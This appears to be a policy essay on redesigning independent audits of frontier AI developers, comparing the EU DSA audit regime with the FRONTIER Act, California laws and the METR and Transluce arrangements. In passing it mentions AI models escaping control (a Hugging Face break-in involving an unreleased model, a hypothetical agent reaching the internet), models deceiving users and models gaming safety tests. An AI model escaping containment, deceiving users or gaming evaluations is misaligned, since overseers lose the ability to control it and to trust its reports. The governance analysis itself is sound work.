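The ten-year limit does not protect auditors from early dismissal, because it sets a maximum term and no minimum. A non-renewable term of about five years, which the developer could end early only with a regulator's consent, would remove both the fear of dismissal and the hope of reappointment. However, it could leave a developer stuck with an incompetent auditor. Alternatively, the regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list, and developers could pay into a common fund that covers the fees. The auditor's income would then not depend on pleasing any one developer, although the regulator might also prefer auditors who avoid embarrassing it.

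Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant further access. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Nothing suggests that this has influenced Transluce, which will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but any evaluator in that position has a reason not to offend the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still need the company's goodwill to do its work. A legal right of access like the DSA's would remove much of that pressure.

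### How much to publish

The publication of audit reports carries over only in part. Publishing a platform audit is useful partly because outsiders can compare the report with the harm they see on the platform. Outsiders cannot see how close a frontier model came to giving useful help with a pathogen, so the report may be almost their only evidence, which makes publication more important. But some details are more dangerous to publish, because an exact account of how testers got past a model's refusals would give attackers instructions.

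Under the DSA, an audit report has a redacted version for the public and a full version for regulators. This arrangement would also suit audits of frontier AI developers, where the full findings could help someone defeat a safeguard. For example, an auditor could publish that specialists needed eleven hours to defeat a safeguard and disclose the method only to the regulator.

Evaluators inside the AI companies work on different terms. Until recently, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, including the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that a six-person METR team has worked at Anthropic without such a veto since October 2026. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

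| | DSA audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the audit requires, by law | "Employee-like", by agreement | Agreed materials; OpenAI decides on further requests (Transluce) |
| Can the company block publication? | No | No | Yes, for results on models used only internally (Transluce) |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information and details that could cause harm | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable (Apollo Research) |
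| Who receives the full text | The Commission and the national regulator | No public authority automatically | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (Transluce) |

OpenAI's restriction on internal models matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds that this model deceives its users, the board committee will find out but the public will not.

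OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer may be guessing or may have incomplete information. But it gives the company influence over the auditor's evidence, and the Delegated Regulation's preamble warns against such contractual limits. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, under which it can ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while the company fixes a weakness that the report would reveal, but without a fixed limit it could work as a veto. The DSA's three months would be a workable maximum.

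Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What redaction costs

Anthropic's arrangement ran into problems within weeks. METR could publish its main conclusions on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but a table in its report listed important evidence that METR could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

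A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December 2026. White said the removed information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that its absence made METR's work hard to verify. The committee had good reason to ask, because METR's published conclusions were that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration, though this second estimate was substantially uncertain.

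Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne makes a good point that a reason to keep information from competitors does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could answer that committees sometimes leak. A regulator with secure premises and a legal duty of confidentiality would be a better recipient, and the DSA's rules on the full text already rely on one.

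A confidential copy would not satisfy everyone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Research on loss of control of AI is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good test results may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

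Readers of a financial audit accept the auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices because standards prescribe much of what the auditor must check, and another accountant would probably reach a similar result. Where methods are not settled, readers can rely on a conclusion based on hidden evidence only as far as they trust the evaluator. Hiding the evidence also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes or improving the methods, so the standards that would justify trust take longer to develop.

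This objection is strong against commercial redactions but much weaker against hiding a method for defeating safeguards on dangerous biology, because publishing it could directly help someone cause a disaster. The rules could make commercial redactions lapse after a year unless the company persuaded a regulator to extend them, since information about how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 may be of little use to competitors by the end of 2027. Dangerous methods could stay secret for as long as they worked, provided that a second group of experts, chosen by neither the company nor its auditor, could examine them.

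## Audit features that must be redesigned

The DSA's rules on auditor independence, access and records would help in auditing any kind of corporate harm, but other parts of its audit suit only platforms. The auditor examines a public service, judges it largely by the company's own benchmarks, and responds to failures with recommendations. At a frontier developer, such an audit could miss the most dangerous model because it has not been released, judge the others by untested standards, and report problems after the harm has occurred.

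US lawmakers have begun to write alternatives. The most ambitious is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step by early September. After the Hugging Face break-in, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models.

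OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed "parts of" the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

California has gone further in one sense, because its two measures are law. The governor signed both on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 provides for independent organizations that assess AI, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

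### Auditing the company instead of the service

The DSA's special duties depend on how many users a service has, but a dangerous model may have no users. An audit of ChatGPT would have had little reason to examine the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The auditor should examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test even though its weights are stored on a poorly protected server and the one manager who worries about this has no power to delay a launch. Testing the model would not reveal the poor security or the manager's lack of authority.

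A company-wide audit could start from a list of every large model the company has trained, where its weights are and who can use them. The auditor would check the list against computing records. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 23 days on 50,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and a company would struggle to hide that. If removing a model's refusals took a ten-thousandth as much computing, the same chips would finish in under four minutes. The auditor could therefore use computing records to find a secret new model, but would also need logs of who altered which weights to find a dangerous change to a known one.

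The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to this approach. It has two levels of outside scrutiny:

- **Large developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their safety framework, much like the one in Illinois.
- **Very large developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They would also need a continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. This assessment would explicitly cover the company's internal use of its models.

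The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons for which a model's help counts, whether or not a human is in charge. The state laws appear not to cover cyberattacks under human supervision.

Its size thresholds leave a different gap. The audits apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a start-up that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would need neither kind of audit, although it would still have to report serious incidents. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if better methods allowed someone to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

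The EU's AI Act covers less of what happens inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research model in the Hugging Face incident might well have fallen under that exclusion. California's SB 813 is about assessing AI systems and models, so assessments under it would naturally focus on products too, although the standards written under it could be broader.

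Auditing a whole company involves unnecessary work. Most of Google's employees, for example, have nothing to do with frontier models. The auditor could limit the work to the people and systems that can use, change or copy such a model, and to the managers who make decisions about it. Even then, the audit could assess only how well the company guards the model's weights, not what a thief does with a stolen copy.

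### Who should set the thresholds

A DSA audit can rely on the company's own benchmarks because people can correct them with experience. If Facebook's rule for blocking repeat offenders is too lenient, the same accounts keep posting, their victims complain, and the Commission can ask why the rule is so weak.

A frontier developer gets no such correction if it sets its danger threshold too high. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can help a novice complete nine of the ten stages of a harmless exercise that stands in for making a pathogen. If the real danger begins at six stages, the company may sell a model that reaches eight for years without anyone noticing the mistake. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own rule would find it compliant.

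Someone other than the developer should therefore have a say in the threshold, but nobody is ideally placed to set it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, notes that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the testers want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Under the European code of practice, developers define levels of risk and justify them to the Commission's AI Office. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators may find that a model has exceeded a risk level, but the developer will have defined that level.

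California's 2025 act also relies on the developer's standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and that a government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed if it waits. The act therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. This reasoning is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against a regulator that can revise a threshold every few months.

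Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the tests and criteria themselves instead of checking the company's choices. Auditors would see more companies than any one developer does, and they could change a test as soon as newer models made it inadequate. But a developer that could choose its auditor would have an obvious reason to pick a lax one.

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors to prevent that. The developer would still write its framework and identify its thresholds, but a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Only a licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO, could assess a very large developer. To get a license, an organization would submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan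 adequate. The organization would lose its license if technology made its methods obsolete.

So the company would no longer write the whole test it has to pass. The weak point is the definition of a pass, because an IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Counting only money, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the catastrophe is below 20%. A model with a one-in-six chance of causing the catastrophe could therefore pass, which is too lax for a safety standard.

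The test also does not account for cheap precautions. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass easily. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, but the developer could pass without it, and under the bill the IVO recommends only the corrections needed to reach the acceptable level. The DSA's wording is better. Article 35 requires a company's measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and leaving out a safeguard that saves fifty times its cost is not reasonable. A redesigned audit could keep that phrase and drop the reliance on the company's benchmarks.

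Comparing benefits with risks also requires the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. One assessor might put it at 1% and another at 30%, and they would reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A threshold based on what a model can do is cruder, but assessors who run the same test should get similar results.

According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene expert working groups that will write standards and procedures for verification organizations. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". These assessments could provide an outside yardstick, but their value will depend on who sits in the working groups. If most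 members work for developers, the standards may resemble existing frameworks.

A regulator that received every developer's test results could also compare them, which an auditor with one client could not do. If nine companies considered a model dangerous once it completed six stages of the pathogen exercise, and the tenth set its threshold at nine stages, the regulator could ask the tenth to explain. Comparison would replace some of the correction that platforms get from complaints, though it would not reveal the problem if all ten companies were too lax in the same way.

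### What should happen when an audit fails

After a negative opinion, a platform has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations, and the Commission may eventually fine it. This works when the problem is slow complaint handling. But if an auditor discovers that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent, a month is far too long to wait, and a fine after an attack would not help the victims.

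The auditor first needs a duty to report serious findings promptly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decides its earlier favorable finding no longer holds would have seven days to send a new report to the government and the developer simultaneously. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A DSA auditor, by contrast, gives its report to the platform, which then passes it on. However, the bill's deadlines start only when the IVO reaches its decision, so it could delay both by continuing to ask for more data.

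Developers would also have to report more themselves. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require that someone has been harmed, but only one kind in the FRONTIER Act does. Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred.

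That wording might have changed the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that these signs did not qualify. But the deadline would depend on what the company knew, not on when its staff understood its significance, so a regulator could have argued that a report was due weeks before the break-in. In a statement on the bill's introduction, Rep. Trahan's office described the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

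The EU's code also sets deadlines, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

An alert is of little use if nobody can act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
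2. A provisional order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. After a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh evidence. The developer can then challenge the order in court.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover later versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on the model's outputs.

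The key term, "imminent catastrophic risk", is loosely defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, a material risk that exists today is "present", so the Secretary could stop almost any model that poses one. But a cautious Secretary might read "imminent" in the ordinary way and wait until an attack was close. The law should allow only one of these readings.

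The bill would also make these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary ignored a referral, no other federal official could act on that ground. An order also could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

The bill also would not require anyone's approval before a release. *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that an earlier draft published in June gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The July version adds the emergency orders but still lets a developer release a model between two six-monthly reports. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that President Trump has signed an executive order asking some companies to give the government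 30 days to review frontier models before release, but Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary.

A short standstill could fill the gap. The developer would tell its auditor two weeks before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. If the auditor raised no alarm, the developer could go ahead without a certificate. If the auditor did raise one, the regulator would decide whether to hold the model for a limited time.

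| | What it covers | Who sets the standard | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | A public service with at least 45 million monthly EU users | The company, subject to the Act's test of "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures | Recommendations; the Commission may fine the company |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models on the EU market, with outside evaluators for some | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Under the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may fine it for refusing |
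| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers, including internal use | The developer and a licensed IVO, under federal minimum rules | Alerts within days; the Secretary may suspend a model |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI systems and models | Working groups under a state agency | Little, because the assessments are voluntary |

The office of Sen. McNerney, SB 813's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an assessment. AB 1405 has more force, but it applies to auditors, barring anyone who is not on the state register from conducting an AI audit.

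### One developer under both sets of rules

Calder is a hypothetical developer that runs a popular chatbot and trains frontier models. Its first audited year, 2029, could run under the DSA's rules or under redesigned ones. Under the redesigned rules, the audit covers the whole company, a regulator approves the capability thresholds, and the auditor gets two weeks' notice before each model is released or widely used internally. The auditor must alert the regulator within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds, and the regulator can hold back a model. Calder must also report a theft of weights within 72 hours of learning about it.

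On 5 March, Calder plans to let a new model work on its internal software, although Calder's monitoring covers only 60% of what the model does. On 10 April, an agent in a closed hacking test reaches the open internet, and staff let the test continue. On 1 June, Calder plans to release the model, which helps novices complete seven of the ten stages of the pathogen exercise. That is below Calder's own limit of nine but above the regulator's limit of six. On 3 September, Calder discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Throughout the year, Calder answers 8% of users' complaints late.

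| Problem | DSA rules | Redesigned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in internal monitoring | Not examined | Auditor finds them between 19 February and 5 March; Calder extends its monitoring before the model starts work |
| Agent reaches the internet | Not examined | Auditor alerts the regulator by 17 April; Calder stops the test |
| Lax limit for biology | Auditor comments on it in December, six months after release | Auditor finds it between 18 May and 1 June; the regulator holds the release until outside specialists have tested the safeguards |
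| Stolen weights | Not examined | Calder tells the regulator by 6 September; the thief keeps the copy |
| Late complaints | Negative conclusion in December; Calder hires more staff in 2030 | Not examined |
| A dangerous ability that no test covers | Missed | Missed |

Under the DSA rules, Calder receives a negative overall opinion only because it was late in handling complaints. A member of the public reading the report in March 2030 would learn that Calder was slow to answer its users. Article 35 would have allowed a bolder auditor to judge the safeguards ineffective, but that verdict would still have come in December.

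The example is favorable to the redesigned rules because it assumes that the auditor is competent and has full access, that the regulator acts within days, and that Calder reports the theft honestly. Holding the release also delays people who would have used the model for good purposes, and nobody will ever know whether the hold prevented anything. Users with complaints are worse off under the redesigned rules, so a company that also runs a very large platform would still need its DSA audit. Neither set of rules can catch a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

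### State inspectors, licenses and lawsuits

Governments could do the checking themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Government inspectors would not depend on developers for fees or goodwill, and they could compare companies and read secret material on secure premises. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test frontier models to a high standard.

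But inspectors answer to a government, and a government that wants its country to win a technological race has a reason to go easy on its leading companies. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or speed. They would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A mixture seems better than either extreme, with private teams doing most of the work inside companies and public inspectors repeating some of it, testing the most dangerous capabilities and deciding about holds.

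Under licensing, a regulator would have to approve each model before it went on sale. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which is attractive when a mistake is irreversible. But no method now available lets a developer prove that the chance of a catastrophe is low enough. A regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every model, and one that accepted less would need some other standard, which brings back the problem of the threshold. Licensing is more reasonable if it covers only models above a defined capability level and requires specific safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but not models. Virginia may also license auditors, since the Transparency Coalition reports that a law passed there this year directs a state commission to recommend ways of doing so.

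Modest measures have had more political success. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. This explains why private audits have spread, but it is not evidence that they work better than licensing. The mildest option is a voluntary commitment. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes one that the White House and several leading companies released this autumn, and calls it a path towards self-regulation.

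Lawsuits against developers work only for catastrophes that would cost no more than the company owns. The FRONTIER Act would still let victims sue the developer, but it would shield the auditor. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Actions consistent with the IVO's obligations and the regulations would not count as willful misconduct.

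Without the liability shield, there might be no willing auditors, because one claim for $1 trillion would bankrupt any of them. But the shield would also give auditors one less reason to be careful. A cap on damages would address both concerns, but it would give auditors only a weak incentive to be careful. If the cap were $30 million and the yearly chance of a catastrophe at the client were 1 in 1,000, the auditor's expected cost would be at most $30,000 a year. That is a tenth of the $300,000 that a strict opinion cost the auditor in the earlier illustration of how auditors lose clients. The threat of losing a license, combined with a regulator that repeats some audits, would be a stronger incentive.

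### When the auditor becomes a regulator

An auditor that can stop a release has power over products worth billions of dollars. The audit firm is unelected, the developer pays it, and under the FRONTIER Act almost nobody could sue it over a catastrophe. It also would not bear the losses from a needless delay, so it might raise an alarm whenever it was unsure. Developers could fairly complain that a private body was governing them without the duties of a public one.

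The best answer is to have one body make the findings and another issue the orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO may report, recommend and refer, but only the Secretary may suspend a model, with written reasons, a hearing and eventual court review. This separation could still become a formality if the Secretary's staff could not check the IVO's technical work, because they might approve every referral and the IVO would in practice decide. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to see whether it reproduces the first one's findings. This is probably the bill's most useful protection for both the public and the developer.

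The bill also gives IVOs mixed incentives. The developer chooses its IVO, which encourages leniency. But an IVO can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to fall short, and the bill lists no penalty for rejecting a safe model, which encourages severity. These pressures might balance, but one will more likely dominate at each firm, so a regulator would have to watch for both leniency and severity. The regulator could publish how often each IVO raised an alarm and how often a second assessment agreed.

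States could also do little to make up for a weak federal regulator, because the bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over audits, transparency or incident reports. It is unclear whether the word "new" leaves existing laws in force, such as the audit duty in Illinois. Roll Call reported a three-year limit on a similar provision in the June draft, but the July text has no end date. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill lets state attorneys general receive the reports and sue over violations, so states could still enforce the federal rules. They probably could not set stricter ones if the federal rules proved too lax.
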